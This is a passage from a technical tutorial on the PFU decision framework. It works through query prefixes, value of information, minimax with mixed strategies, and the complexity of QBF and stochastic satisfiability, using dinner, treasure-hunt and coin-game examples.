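\text{Tree}\big((\textstyle\sum, S)\,R,\; A\big) &= \sum_{a \,:\, P(a \mid A) \neq 0} P(a \mid A) \times \text{Tree}(R,\; A a)
\end{aligned}
$$

When the prefix is empty, every variable has a value and the answer is the total utility of that outcome. The other lines work like expectiminimax and produce a policy in the same way, but they skip forbidden choices and impossible events.

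A choice is allowed if at least one way of completing it satisfies all the rules. The restaurant can serve fish because white wine goes with it, but once the fish has been ordered, red wine is no longer allowed. The network's second normalisation condition excludes dead ends, so every decision node has at least one allowed choice.

### Three dinners

In the first dinner query, Peter orders without knowing who will come:

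$$\max_{\text{dish, wine}} \;\; \sum_{\text{who comes, who stays}}$$

Here and below, amounts are in thousands of dollars. If Peter orders meat and red wine, John stays and Mary leaves, so this menu is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. John leaves if the wine is white, so both menus with white wine are worth −∞. The maximum is 6, so Peter should order meat and red wine.

This result depends heavily on the −∞ that Peter assigns to John's leaving. Fish with white wine would bring in 0.4 × 50 = 20 from Mary. If Peter assigned John's leaving a finite value −L instead, the fish menu would be worth 20 − 0.6L, which is more than 6 whenever L is below 23.3. So Peter orders meat only if he would rather lose about $23,000 than have his best friend leave.

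In the second query, Peter sees who has come before he orders:

$$\sum_{\text{who comes}} \;\; \max_{\text{dish, wine}} \;\; \sum_{\text{who stays}}$$

The policy now has two cases. If John comes, the best menu is meat with red wine, worth 10. If Mary comes, it is fish with white wine, worth 50. The value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. Pralet and colleagues attribute the gain of 20 to observing who is present. Peter could therefore pay up to $20,000 for the guest list and do at least as well as he would by ordering without it.

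In the third query, the restaurant chooses the main course and Peter assumes the worst about its choice. He then sees who has come and picks the wine:

$$\min_{\text{dish}} \;\; \sum_{\text{who comes}} \;\; \max_{\text{wine}} \;\; \sum_{\text{who stays}}$$

If the restaurant serves meat, Peter picks red wine for John and gets 10. Mary leaves whichever wine he picks, so meat is worth 6. If the restaurant serves fish, the only wine is white. Mary would stay and invest 50, but John would leave, and the 0.6 chance of −∞ makes fish worth −∞. An adversarial restaurant therefore serves fish, and the value is −∞ even though Peter chooses the wine last, with full knowledge of the guests. A cooperative restaurant would serve meat, and the value would be 6.

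### Free variables

Pralet and colleagues call the variables that a prefix leaves out free variables. The answer is then a function that gives one value for each combination of their values. To compare all the menus at once, one can leave out both the dish and the wine and only sum over the guests:

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 6 | −∞ |
| Fish | ◊ | −∞ |

The answer to the first dinner query is the maximum of this table, ignoring the unfeasible value ◊. If a hostile restaurant chose both the dish and the wine before anyone arrived, the answer would be the table's minimum, −∞.

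A query can also leave only the dish out of the prefix, to ask what wine Peter should order for each main course the restaurant might serve. The prefix then starts with the sum over who comes, and the answer is 6 for meat and −∞ for fish. In the third query, the restaurant picks the lower of these two values. Similarly, leaving the starting state of a Markov decision process out of the prefix gives a value and a policy for each possible starting state.

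Only decision variables may be free. Pralet and colleagues depart from this rule in an example that computes the probabilities of one variable in a Bayesian network by summing over all the others, which leaves an environment variable free. A query that follows the rule gives the same probability for a given value if that value has utility 1, the variable's other values have utility 0, and the query sums over every variable.

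### Queries with a threshold

A bounded query checks whether a plan is good enough. It adds a threshold θ to the network and the prefix, and its answer is "true" if the value of the query is at least θ and "false" otherwise. With a threshold of 10, Peter gets "false" if he orders without knowing who is coming and "true" if he sees the guests first.

If some variables are free, a bounded query sorts their values into two groups. The query for menus worth at least 5 returns "true" only for meat with red wine. It returns "false" for fish with red wine because that menu's value is ◊, which is not a utility and so cannot reach a threshold. A "false" can therefore mean either that a menu is worth too little or that the restaurant does not serve it.

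Bounded queries cover several problems about logical formulas. One is E-MAJSAT, which divides a formula's variables into chosen and random ones. The task is to decide whether some setting of the chosen variables makes the formula true for at least half of the settings of the random ones. For x ∧ y, with x chosen and y random, the answer is yes, because setting x to true makes the formula true for one of y's two values. The query takes a maximum over the chosen variables and a sum over the random ones, then compares the result with a threshold of ½. If every variable is random and there is no threshold, the query's value is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Multiplying this share by the number of assignments gives the number of solutions.

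Pralet and colleagues point out that a bounded query is easier to answer, because the threshold lets a search stop early. If the threshold is 5 and Peter orders without knowing who comes, the search can end as soon as it finds that meat with red wine is worth 6. A "no" takes more work, since the search must rule out every menu. Repeated bounded queries can also find the value, and ten are enough if it must be one of 1,024 known levels.

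### The direct answer

The decision tree has a clear meaning, but it uses conditional probabilities that the network often does not contain. Computing P(a | A) requires summing over all the variables that are still open, which usually takes time exponential in their number. This sum has to be computed again at each chance node.

The second definition avoids these probabilities altogether. It combines all the local functions and applies the operators of the prefix to the result, from right to left:

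$$\text{Answer}(Q) = \text{prefix} \;\Big[ \big( \textstyle\bigwedge F_i \big) \star \Big( \big( \prod P_i \big) \times \big( \sum U_i \big) \Big) \Big]$$

Every operator now runs over all the values of its variables, including the forbidden and the impossible ones.

A small version of the treasure hunt, without Peter and with all the doors unlocked, allows a comparison. John listens at one door, say door A, and then opens a door. The treasure is worth €10,000, the gangster robs him of €4,000, and the six possible positions are equally likely.

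For the tree, one first needs the probability that John hears the dog, which is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities that the gangster is behind A, B and C are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 if John hears the dog, and 1/9, 1/3 and 5/9 if he hears nothing. The treasure is equally likely to be behind either of the other two doors. One can then work out John's expected gain from opening each door, given what he has heard.

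The direct calculation uses only the tables in the network. Take the case in which John hears the dog and opens C. He can find the treasure there with the gangster behind A, which contributes ⅙ × 0.8 × 10, or with the gangster behind B, which contributes ⅙ × 0.4 × 10. The gangster cannot be behind C if John hears the dog at A, so the total is 2. The table shows all six cases, in thousands of euros:

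| John hears the dog | Door he opens | Decision tree | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | A | −1 | −0.4 |
| yes | B | 2 | 0.8 |
| yes | C | 5 | 2 |
| no | A | 4 | 2.4 |
| no | B | 2 | 1.2 |
| no | C | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the direct figure is 0.4 times the tree figure, and 0.4 is the probability of hearing the dog. In the last three, the factor is 0.6. Multiplying the figures for all three doors by the same positive number does not change which door is best, so under both methods John should open C if he hears the dog and A if he doesn't. The tree method then weights the two best gains, which gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. The direct figures already include the weights, so adding them gives the same result, 2 + 2.4 = 4.4.

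Listening at C is worth the same by symmetry, and listening at B is worth only 3.2. The value of the query is therefore €4,400, compared with €2,000 if John opens a door without listening.

### Why the two answers agree

Pralet and colleagues prove that the two definitions give the same value for every query, as long as the measure of uncertainty allows conditioning. The proof generalises the argument used for influence diagrams, which moves each probability to the right past the maxima, to cover minima, abstract operators and forbidden choices as well.

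The first step moves every conditional probability to the right of all the operators. A factor p can pass a maximum or a minimum because weighting two utilities by the same p never reverses their order. It can pass the aggregation operator ⊕ᵤ because ⊗ₚᵤ distributes over it. When p is next to another probability, the rule for compound lotteries merges the two into one. The operators in a PFU network must have all three of these properties.

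The next step shows that the merged probabilities form the joint distribution. In John's case, the chain rule gives

$$P(\text{hears} \mid \text{listens}) \times P(\text{gangster, treasure} \mid \text{hears, listens}) = P(\text{hears, gangster, treasure} \,\|\, \text{listens})$$

The right-hand side is the product of the network's own tables. In a longer prefix, the chain rule works only if the probability of each event does not depend on decisions that come after it. The fourth condition on prefixes guarantees this by requiring any environment variable that a decision can influence to come after that decision. When one sums over such a variable to find the probability of an earlier event, its functions add up to 1 and disappear. For example, the door John will open has no effect on the probability that he hears the dog.

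The direct calculation includes branches that the tree skips, but they do not change the result, because elimination operators ignore the ◊ of a forbidden choice and an impossible event contributes only 0ᵤ. Without the rule for impossible events, the case in which John comes, gets red wine and leaves would lower the value of the best menu from 6 to −∞, even though it cannot happen.

The theorem also states that the optimal policies are the same. With probabilities, this is correct for every situation that can arise, because multiplying by a positive factor preserves both differences and ties. With possibility degrees, it is correct only if a policy counts as optimal whenever it achieves the value of the whole query, even if it does badly in some unlikely situation. Suppose wet weather has possibility 0.3, and an agent who uses the optimistic rule can choose between utilities of 0.5 and 0.9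 when it is wet. At that node of the tree, 0.9 is better. The direct calculation compares min(0.3, 0.5) with min(0.3, 0.9), and both equal 0.3. The value of the query is the same either way, but the recorded policy may contain the worse choice for wet weather.

### What the theorem assumes

Conditioning requires a form of division. If p is a lower degree of plausibility than q, exactly one degree r must satisfy p = r ⊗ₚ q. If p and q are equal and not 0ₚ, several degrees may satisfy the equation, but there must be a largest one, and it must not exceed 1ₚ. There must also be a form of subtraction. If p is lower than q, exactly one degree s must satisfy q = s ⊕ₚ p. Probabilities, possibility degrees and surprise ranks all meet these requirements.

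Dividing one pair of degrees by another does not always give a unique result. Pralet and colleagues suggest using such pairs to handle two probability distributions at once, for instance when two experts disagree. Multiplying (0.4, 0) by (0.5, r) gives (0.2, 0) for any number r, because anything times 0 is 0. The theorem therefore does not apply to pairs, although it applies to each expert's probabilities separately. One can still compute the direct answer for pairs, but Pralet and colleagues consider its meaning in terms of decision theory an open question.

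The theorem also leaves out belief functions, which do not fit into a PFU network. *Generalized Expected Utility as a Universal Decision Rule* provides an algebraic expected utility for such measures, but the proof above depends on splitting a group of outcomes into its members.

Queries also require any two utilities to be comparable, so that every decision node has a best and a worst choice. Pralet and colleagues outline an extension to partially ordered utilities. It works if every pair of utilities has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, and if weighting by a plausibility preserves these bounds.

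### One fixed order and no forgetting

A prefix puts its groups of variables in a fixed order. The order within a group does not matter, because its variables share an associative and commutative operator. Whoever writes the query must know the order of events in advance. They cannot use a query to determine whether John should listen before or after some other step, or leave open when an opponent will move. Pralet and colleagues name influence diagrams with unordered decisions as a starting point for lifting this restriction.

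The framework also assumes no-forgetting, meaning that whoever makes a decision knows every value settled earlier in the prefix. With a single decision maker, this is an assumption about memory, but with several it also means that they share all their information, even with opponents. Suppose Peter hears the dog and decides whether to block one of the doors, and John then opens a door without knowing what Peter heard. "Peter hears" must come before Peter's decision, because he acts on it, and Peter's decision must come before John's. John would then know what Peter heard, so no single order describes this situation. Without no-forgetting, the best decision may be a random one, such as opening door A with some probability and door B otherwise.

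## Why the order of the operators matters

In the previous section, Peter gained $20,000 by ordering after his guest had arrived, although only the order of the operators in the prefix had changed. Moving a maximum to the right gives the decision maker more information, and moving a minimum to the right does the same for an opponent, so we can predict which way the value will move.

### Three inequalities

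Let u(a, x) be a table of utilities, where a is a choice and x is a chance event with probability p(x). Choosing after the event is at least as good as choosing before it:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\max_a u(a,x) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_x p(x)\,u(a,x)$$

To prove this, let a* be the best choice for someone who cannot see x. For every x, the maximum of u(a, x) over a is at least u(a*, x), and averaging over x preserves this inequality.

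An opponent who chooses after the event does at least as much harm as one who chooses before it:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\min_b u(b,x) \;\le\; \min_b \sum_x p(x)\,u(b,x)$$

This is the same statement with −u in place of u.

When two opponents choose, each does at least as well by choosing second:

$$\max_a \min_b u(a,b) \;\le\; \min_b \max_a u(a,b)$$

Any entry u(a, b) is at least the minimum of its row and at most the maximum of its column. Every row minimum is therefore at most every column maximum, so the largest row minimum is at most the smallest column maximum. Karlin and Peres (2015) point out in *Game Theory, Alive* that these two values usually differ.

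All this also holds for neighbouring operators in a longer prefix. The table u is then what remains after everything further right is eliminated, and the operators further left never turn an improvement into a loss. The proofs need only that property, which Pralet and colleagues require of every ⊕ᵤ, so they also cover possibility degrees and surprise ranks.

With optimistic possibility degrees, observing something before deciding never raises the value, because ⊕ᵤ is itself a maximum and can be swapped with the decision maker's maximum. The agent judges each plan by its most favourable plausible outcome, so it already counts on that outcome before observing anything.

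The comparison between two opponents can fail in PFU networks, because its proof uses the entry u(a, b), which does not exist if the rules forbid that pair. Suppose that in the original dinner a hostile restaurant picks the dish, Peter picks the wine, and neither knows who is coming. If the restaurant goes first, it serves fish, Peter has to take white wine, and the value is −∞. If Peter goes first, he orders red wine, the restaurant can serve only meat, and the value is 6. Peter does better by moving first because his choice limits what the restaurant can serve.

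### A dinner with a finite loss

The following variant of the dinner, which is not in the paper by Pralet and colleagues, replaces the −∞ for John's leaving with a loss of 20. Amounts are again in thousands of dollars. The restaurant picks the dish, and Peter picks the wine afterwards, knowing who has come. If he picks well, the outcomes are:

| Dish | John comes (0.6) | Mary comes (0.4) | Average |
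|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fish | −20 | 50 | 8 |

A restaurant that picks the dish before it knows who is coming can only choose between the two averages. One that picks afterwards can choose separately in each column. The two prefixes are

$$\mathrm{op}_{\text{dish}} \sum_{\text{who comes}} \max_{\text{wine}} \sum_{\text{who stays}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{\text{who comes}} \mathrm{op}_{\text{dish}} \; \max_{\text{wine}} \sum_{\text{who stays}}$$

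where op is a maximum for a cooperative restaurant and a minimum for an adversarial one. If a fair coin picks the dish, op is a sum, and the dish becomes an environment variable with probability ½ for each value.

| Who or what settles the dish | Before attendance is known | After attendance is known |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative restaurant | 8 | 26 |
| Adversarial restaurant | 6 | −12 |
| Fair coin | 7 | 7 |

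A cooperative restaurant that knows who the guest is serves John meat and Mary fish, which gives 26, the same value as when Peter ordered after seeing his guest. An adversarial restaurant serves John fish and Mary meat, which gives 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 0 = −12. If a coin decides, the value stays at 7 because the result of the toss doesn't depend on the guest.

Peter loses only 2 if the restaurant is hostile instead of friendly when it chooses before attendance is known, but 38 when it chooses afterwards. Whether he can trust the restaurant therefore matters far more when it knows the attendance.

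The list raises the value by 18 with a friendly restaurant and lowers it by 18 with a hostile one. These amounts are equal because there are only two dishes. Each guest's better and worse dishes are meat and fish in some order, so their values have the same sum, and 26 + (−12) must equal 8 + 6. With three dishes, the two amounts would generally differ.

### News that reaches both sides

The decision maker and the opponent can also receive information at the same time, which may raise or lower the value. In an example by Karlin and Peres, a coin toss decides which of two games is played. Player 1 picks the row and wants a high number, while player 2 picks the column and wants a low one.

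| | Heads, left | Heads, right | Tails, left | Tails, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Down | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If neither player knows the result of the toss, they play for the averages, and player 1 gets 2.5 by choosing "down". If both know it, the value is 1 after heads and 2 after tails, or 1.5 on average. Moving the coin leftwards through the prefix one step at a time accounts for the difference:

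$$\max_{\text{row}} \min_{\text{column}} \sum_{\text{coin}} = 2.5, \qquad \max_{\text{row}} \sum_{\text{coin}} \min_{\text{column}} = 1, \qquad \sum_{\text{coin}} \max_{\text{row}} \min_{\text{column}} = 1.5$$

Telling player 2 the result costs player 1 1.5. Telling player 1 as well recovers 0.5.

### The value of information

For a single decision maker, the gain from seeing x before choosing a is the value of information. Dittmer and Jensen (2013), in *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*, describe it as the difference in expected value between two models that differ only in the order of observations and decisions. In the query language, the two models are the same network with different prefixes.

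The value of an observation also depends on which decision it precedes. Suppose Peter picks both the dish and the wine in the finite dinner. Without any information, he orders fish with white wine, which is worth 8. If he sees the guest after choosing the dish but before choosing the wine, the best he can do is still 8, so the observation is worth nothing. If he sees the guest before choosing the dish, he gets 26, so the observation is worth 18.

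If Peter values each extra dollar equally, these amounts are also the most he would pay for the information. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013) defines the value of perfect information as the most that the decision maker would pay for it. This amount is never negative, but it can differ from the gain in expected money. For example, someone might win $100 for guessing a fair coin toss correctly and have a utility equal to the square root of the money. Guessing blindly gives them an expected utility of ½ × √100 = 5. Learning the result first for a price ρ gives them a utility of √(100 − ρ), which equals 5 when ρ is $75. They would therefore pay up to $75, of which $50 is the increase in their expected winnings and $25 is what they would pay to remove the risk.

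Sometimes the structure of the network shows that information isn't worth buying. Poh and Horvitz prove that if y gives no further information about the utility once x is known, then learning y is worth at most as much as learning x, provided the decision influences neither. Mr Holmes, for example, can phone his neighbour about the alarm. The neighbour's reply bears on his losses only through what it reveals about a burglary. If he knew whether there was a burglary, he would save the €20 he otherwise expects to lose. The reply is therefore worth at most €20, and the phone call costs him €1,000. This argument does not require the probability of any reply.

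Observing something before a decision also makes sense only if the decision does not influence it. Dittmer and Jensen give the example of a farmer who decides in April whether to spray a crop against a fungus that may attack in May. The farmer cannot observe the attack before deciding, because spraying influences it. Poh and Horvitz use a reformulation by Ronald Howard that avoids this problem by introducing a variable for how the crop would respond: attacked in any case, attacked only if unsprayed, and so on. Spraying does not change this variable, so one can ask what it would be worth to know it in April. The variable and the farmer's decision together determine whether the attack occurs.

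A query can also include the decision to buy information. Dittmer and Jensen add a decision about whether to observe, together with a copy of the variable that has an extra value, "no observation". If the guest list costs Peter 5, the prefix is

$$\max_{\text{buy}} \; \sum_{\text{list}} \; \max_{\text{dish, wine}} \; \sum_{\text{who comes, who stays}}$$

where "list" shows the guest's name if Peter has bought it and "no observation" otherwise. The value is the larger of 8 and 26 − 5, so he should buy the list and expect 21. Dittmer and Jensen consider such models neither simple nor intuitive, and prefer to compare the two orders directly.

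### When neighbours can change places

Swapping neighbouring operators of the same kind doesn't change the value, as long as the new prefix is still valid. This is why 7 appears twice in the coin's row of the dinner table.

A maximum or a minimum can change places with a sum, and a maximum with a minimum, if no local function links their variables. In the trader's problem from the opening section, no function contains both the weather and the rival's position, so the rival's best position is the same in dry and wet weather. Seeing the weather first therefore doesn't help the rival, and the value is 4.6 in either order.

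The order of two variables can also matter when they are linked only through variables further to the right. In the dinner example, no local function contains both the dish and "John comes", but the restaurant's rule links the dish to the wine, and John's taste links the wine to "John comes". Eliminating Peter's choice of wine leaves a function of both the dish and "John comes", so their order matters.

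Pralet, Schiex and Verfaillie (2012), in *From influence diagrams to multi-operator cluster DAGs*, look systematically for operators that can be reordered. In one of their examples, the prefix takes a maximum over x₁, …, xₙ, then a sum over y, then a maximum over xₙ₊₁. Only x₁ shares a function with y, so the maximum over x₁ must stay before the sum, but the other maxima can go on either side of it. This lets a solver eliminate the variables in an order that requires less computation.

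Operators may also be interchangeable even when their variables share a function. The trader's pitch and the rival's position share one, but setting up nearby is the rival's best reply to either pitch. If the rival has to set up first, the value is still 4.6. Discovering this requires looking at the numbers, whereas missing links are visible from the scopes alone.

### Simultaneous moves

In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let a and b be the sides they show. The two possible orders give

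$$\max_a \min_b u(a,b) = -1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_b \max_a u(a,b) = +1$$

In the left-hand expression, player 2 sees player 1's coin and shows the opposite side. In the right-hand one, player 1 sees player 2's coin and copies it. Neither expression describes the game, in which each player chooses without seeing the other's coin.

Each player can guarantee an average of 0 by randomising, but no prefix of maxima and minima over a and b has that value. These operators only select entries of the table, and every entry is −1 or +1. A sum could produce 0, but only if the network already contained probabilities for one of the coins, in which case that player would no longer be choosing.

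A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move. If player 1 shows heads with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q − 1 against heads and 1 − 2q against tails. The lower of these is highest at q = ½, where both are 0. The same calculation for player 2 also gives ½ and 0. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that the two guarantees coincide in every finite game in which one player wins what the other loses. This is the minimax theorem:

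$$\max_q \min_r \sum_{a,b} q(a)\,r(b)\,u(a,b) \;=\; \min_r \max_q \sum_{a,b} q(a)\,r(b)\,u(a,b)$$

Here q and r are the two players' mixed strategies. Since the order no longer matters, player 1 loses nothing by announcing the probabilities in advance, as long as the coin stays hidden.

The value with mixed strategies is not always halfway between the results for the two orders. Karlin and Peres describe a game in which one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps its contents. The picker gets 0 if the hider sees the choice first, and 1 if the hider must show the coins first. If the picker chooses the left hand with probability q, the average gain is q against one coin on the left and 2(1 − q) against two on the right. These are equal at q = ⅔, so the value is ⅔.

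### Mixing probabilities as variables

The formula in the minimax theorem looks like a query, and one can build a network for it. The decision variables are now q and r, and the moves a and b become environment variables with the probabilities that q and r give them. The prefix is a maximum over q, a minimum over r and a sum over a and b. For matching pennies, the value of the query is 0.

q and r can take any value between 0 and 1, but variables in a PFU network have finitely many values. Pralet and colleagues say that lifting this restriction is not trivial. Sums over continuous environment variables become integrals, and a maximum over a continuous domain may not exist, just as there is no largest number below 1. Neither problem arises in the minimax theorem, because there are finitely many moves and the best mixtures exist. But the general framework would need conditions that guarantee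 this.

The existing rules allow a finite approximation. If both players in the hidden-coin game can use only probabilities in steps of 0.1, the query's value is 0.6 with the maximum first and 0.7 with the minimum first. The true value, ⅔, lies between them. With steps of 0.01, the two values are 0.66 and 0.67.

The theorem also applies to longer games. Kjeldsen (2001) explains in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that von Neumann replaced all of a player's moves with a single choice of strategy, a complete plan for every situation that might arise, and replaced chance events with expected values. Each player then chooses one plan without knowing the other's. The number of plans grows very quickly. The trader's rival, who has two options in each of four situations, has 2⁴ = 16 plans. Ten yes-or-no observations before a single two-way choice would produce 1,024 possible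 situations and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ plans.

### Why observed moves need no randomising

Now let player 2 see player 1's coin before choosing. Player 2 has four plans:

| Player 1 shows | Always heads | Always tails | Copy | Show the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The largest row minimum and the smallest column maximum are both −1, so the order in which the players pick their plans makes no difference, and neither gains by randomising. Player 2's plan already takes into account what player 2 sees.

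The same is true of any query in which the players move one after another and see everything that has happened. At each decision, the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the options, so it lies between the worst and the best of them. Later players see which option was chosen and respond to it, whatever its probability was. One can therefore work backwards from the last decision, replacing each random choice with a single best option, without making the player who chooses worse off. This is why policies in the PFU framework do not need to randomise. With finitely many values, an optimal policy that does not randomise always exists.

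In matching pennies with hidden coins, this argument fails at the first step. The value of "heads" to player 1 depends on what player 2 does, and player 2 can respond only to how often player 1 shows heads. Private observations, such as the cards in a player's hand, can make randomising useful for the same reason, even when the players take turns.

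## The Boolean counterpart and the complexity of queries

The order of the operators matters even when every variable is true or false and the only utilities are 1 for success and 0 for failure. In this case, queries become quantified formulas, and computer scientists know a lot about how hard those are to evaluate.

### One definition for three languages

Let φ be the part of a quantified formula that follows the prefix. Usually φ is a series of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins variables or their negations by "or". As before, QBF uses ∃ and ∀, SSAT uses ∃ and the random quantifier, and XSSAT uses all three. The random quantifier Rᵖ makes its variable true with a given probability p, which no longer has to be ½. Write Q for the rest of the prefix, and φ[x=1] and φ[x=0] for φ with x set to true or false. The value of a formula is then

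$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Val}(\exists x\, Q\, \varphi) &= \max\big(\text{Val}(Q\,\varphi[x{=}1]),\; \text{Val}(Q\,\varphi[x{=}0])\big) \\
\text{Val}(\forall x\, Q\, \varphi) &= \min\big(\text{Val}(Q\,\varphi[x{=}1]),\; \text{Val}(Q\,\varphi[x{=}0])\big) \\
\text{Val}(\mathsf{R}^p x\, Q\, \varphi) &= p \cdot \text{Val}(Q\,\varphi[x{=}1]) + (1-p) \cdot \text{Val}(Q\,\varphi[x{=}0])
\end{aligned}
$$

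When the prefix is empty, every variable has a value, and the result is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

*An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (He and Thielscher, 2026) uses XSSAT to compute the highest achievable probability of winning small board games with random moves. Chance often has to pick among more than two moves, so the encoding combines several Boolean variables. For three equally likely moves, a variable with probability ⅓ decides whether chance plays move C. If not, a second variable with probability ½ decides between A and B, so each has probability ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. Boolean variables can therefore represent variables with any finite number of values.

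### One formula under several prefixes

Take the formula

$$\varphi = (\lnot x \lor y) \land (\lnot y \lor z) \land (\lnot z \lor x)$$

The clauses form a cycle of implications from x to y to z and back to x, so φ is true exactly when all three variables have the same value. Let z be true with probability 0.7. A player who wants φ to be true controls the ∃ variables, and an opponent controls the ∀ variables.

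| Prefix | Value | Best play |
|---|---|---|
| ∃x ∀y R z | 0 | The opponent sees x and sets y to the opposite |
| ∀y ∃x R z | 0.3 | The opponent sets y to false, and the player copies it |
| ∃y ∃x R z | 0.7 | The player sets both variables to true |
| R z ∃y ∃x | 1 | The player sees z and copies it twice |

For the prefix ∀y ∃x R z, the player should always set x equal to y, since φ is certainly false if x and y differ. The formula is then true with probability 0.7 if y is true and 0.3 if y is false, so the opponent makes y false, and the resulting probability is 0.3.

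If z moves to the front of this prefix, the opponent sees z and sets y to the opposite, so the value drops from 0.3 to 0. If z moves only one place to the left, to ∀y R z ∃x, the player sees z but the value stays at 0.3, because no choice of x can fix a disagreement between y and z.

### From satisfiability to PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory they need as the input grows. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is complete for a larger class if it belongs to that class and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every other problem in the class into it.

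A quantified formula becomes a yes-or-no problem once it has a threshold, as in a bounded query. Littman (1999), in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability*, matches several kinds of prefix with complexity classes and with problems about networks. The table adds QBF:

| Problem | Prefix | Complete for | Corresponding network problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | only ∃ | NP | Most probable complete explanation of the evidence |
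| MAJSAT | only R | PP | Probability of an event given the evidence |
| E-MAJSAT | all ∃, then all R | NP^PP | Most probable values of some of the variables |
| SSAT | ∃ and R alternate | PSPACE | Solving an influence diagram |
| QBF | ∃ and ∀ alternate | PSPACE | Winning against an opponent |

NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof checkable in polynomial time. For SAT, the proof is a satisfying assignment. Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to SAT, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which is still open. In Mr Holmes's network, the corresponding problem is to find the most likely combination of burglary, earthquake and alarm, given what the neighbour said.

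MAJSAT is the problem of deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula, so a single satisfying assignment proves very little. If all three variables in φ are fair coins, only two of the eight assignments satisfy it, so the answer is "no". PP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins outputs "yes" with probability at least ½ exactly when "yes" is correct. The probability may fall short of ½ by as little as one assignment in 2ⁿ, so running the algorithm a few thousand times generally doesn't determine the answer. Holmes has a problem of this kind if he wants the overall probability of a burglary, because he must add up the probabilities of all the combinations that include one.

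MAJSAT is at least as hard as SAT. To test whether a formula φ with n variables is satisfiable, one can add a variable w and build a new formula. When w is true, the new formula holds for every assignment except the one that makes all n original variables true. When w is false, it holds exactly when φ does. The new formula therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 satisfying assignments plus those of φ, out of 2ⁿ⁺¹. This is at least half if and only if φ is satisfiable. For the agreement formula above, the count is 7 + 2 = 9 out of 16.

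E-MAJSAT combines guessing and counting. An algorithm for a problem in NP^PP may guess a solution, as in NP, and then use a PP computation to check it. If the player chooses x and y in the agreement formula and a fair coin determines z, setting both x and y to true succeeds for half of the coin's outcomes, so the answer is "yes". Peter's dinner has this form when he orders without knowing who will come, because he makes all his choices first and evaluating a menu requires a sum over everything that may follow.

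In SSAT, the player can react to earlier chance outcomes, so a plan is a policy instead of a list of values. After thirty coin tosses, a single decision may need a different entry for each of a billion histories. Such a plan is too long to serve as a proof that one could check quickly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It includes NP, PP and NP^PP, because an algorithm can try all the assignments one by one, reusing the same memory.

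The complexity of a QBF also depends on how many times it switches between ∃ and ∀. Fan and Jiang (2024), in *Unifying Decision and Function Queries in Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, explain that QBFs with a fixed number of switches form a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. The question "Is there a choice of x that works for every y?" is one level above SAT. QBF is PSPACE-complete only if the number of switches can grow with the formula.

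Every clause in the agreement formula has two literals (variables or negated variables), and both SAT and QBF have polynomial-time algorithms for formulas of this kind. But Teige and Fränzle (2012), in *Generalized Craig Interpolation for Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability Problems*, cite their earlier result that SSAT remains PSPACE-complete with two literals per clause. Randomness therefore makes these formulas harder than an opponent does, at least in terms of complexity classes.

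All these classes describe worst cases and are a poor guide to run times on typical formulas. In Littman's experiments with random formulas, for example, the hardest MAJSAT problems took more work than the hardest SSAT problems.

### Faster algorithms for SAT and counting

Until October 2026, many results in complexity theory rested on the exponential-time hypothesis. It holds that any algorithm for SAT with three literals per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it that month. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed clause length, and the main factor in its running time is

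$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than n, but still much too fast for polynomial time. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, as does the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For queries, both algorithms handle prefixes with a single operator, either all maxima or all sums.

They have no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses; no computer could store a larger input.

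### Why bounded queries are PSPACE-complete

The recursive definition of a query's value is also an algorithm. It tries the first value of the leftmost variable, evaluates the rest of the query, and keeps only the resulting number. It then does the same for the next value and combines the two numbers by max, min or sum. At any moment, it stores only one partial assignment and one intermediate result for each variable. For thirty Boolean variables, it visits more than a billion leaves but stores only thirty values and thirty intermediate results. Answering a bounded query therefore takes polynomial memory, which places the problem in PSPACE.

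Pralet and colleagues assume here that every operator returns its result in constant time. This is a simplification even for probabilities, because the numbers get longer. Multiplying thirty probabilities with two decimal places can produce sixty decimal places. But adding a billion such products creates no further decimal places and at most about ten extra digits before the decimal point, so the numbers remain short enough for the argument to hold. Abstract operators need a separate check, because the algebraic conditions do not limit how much memory a result takes.

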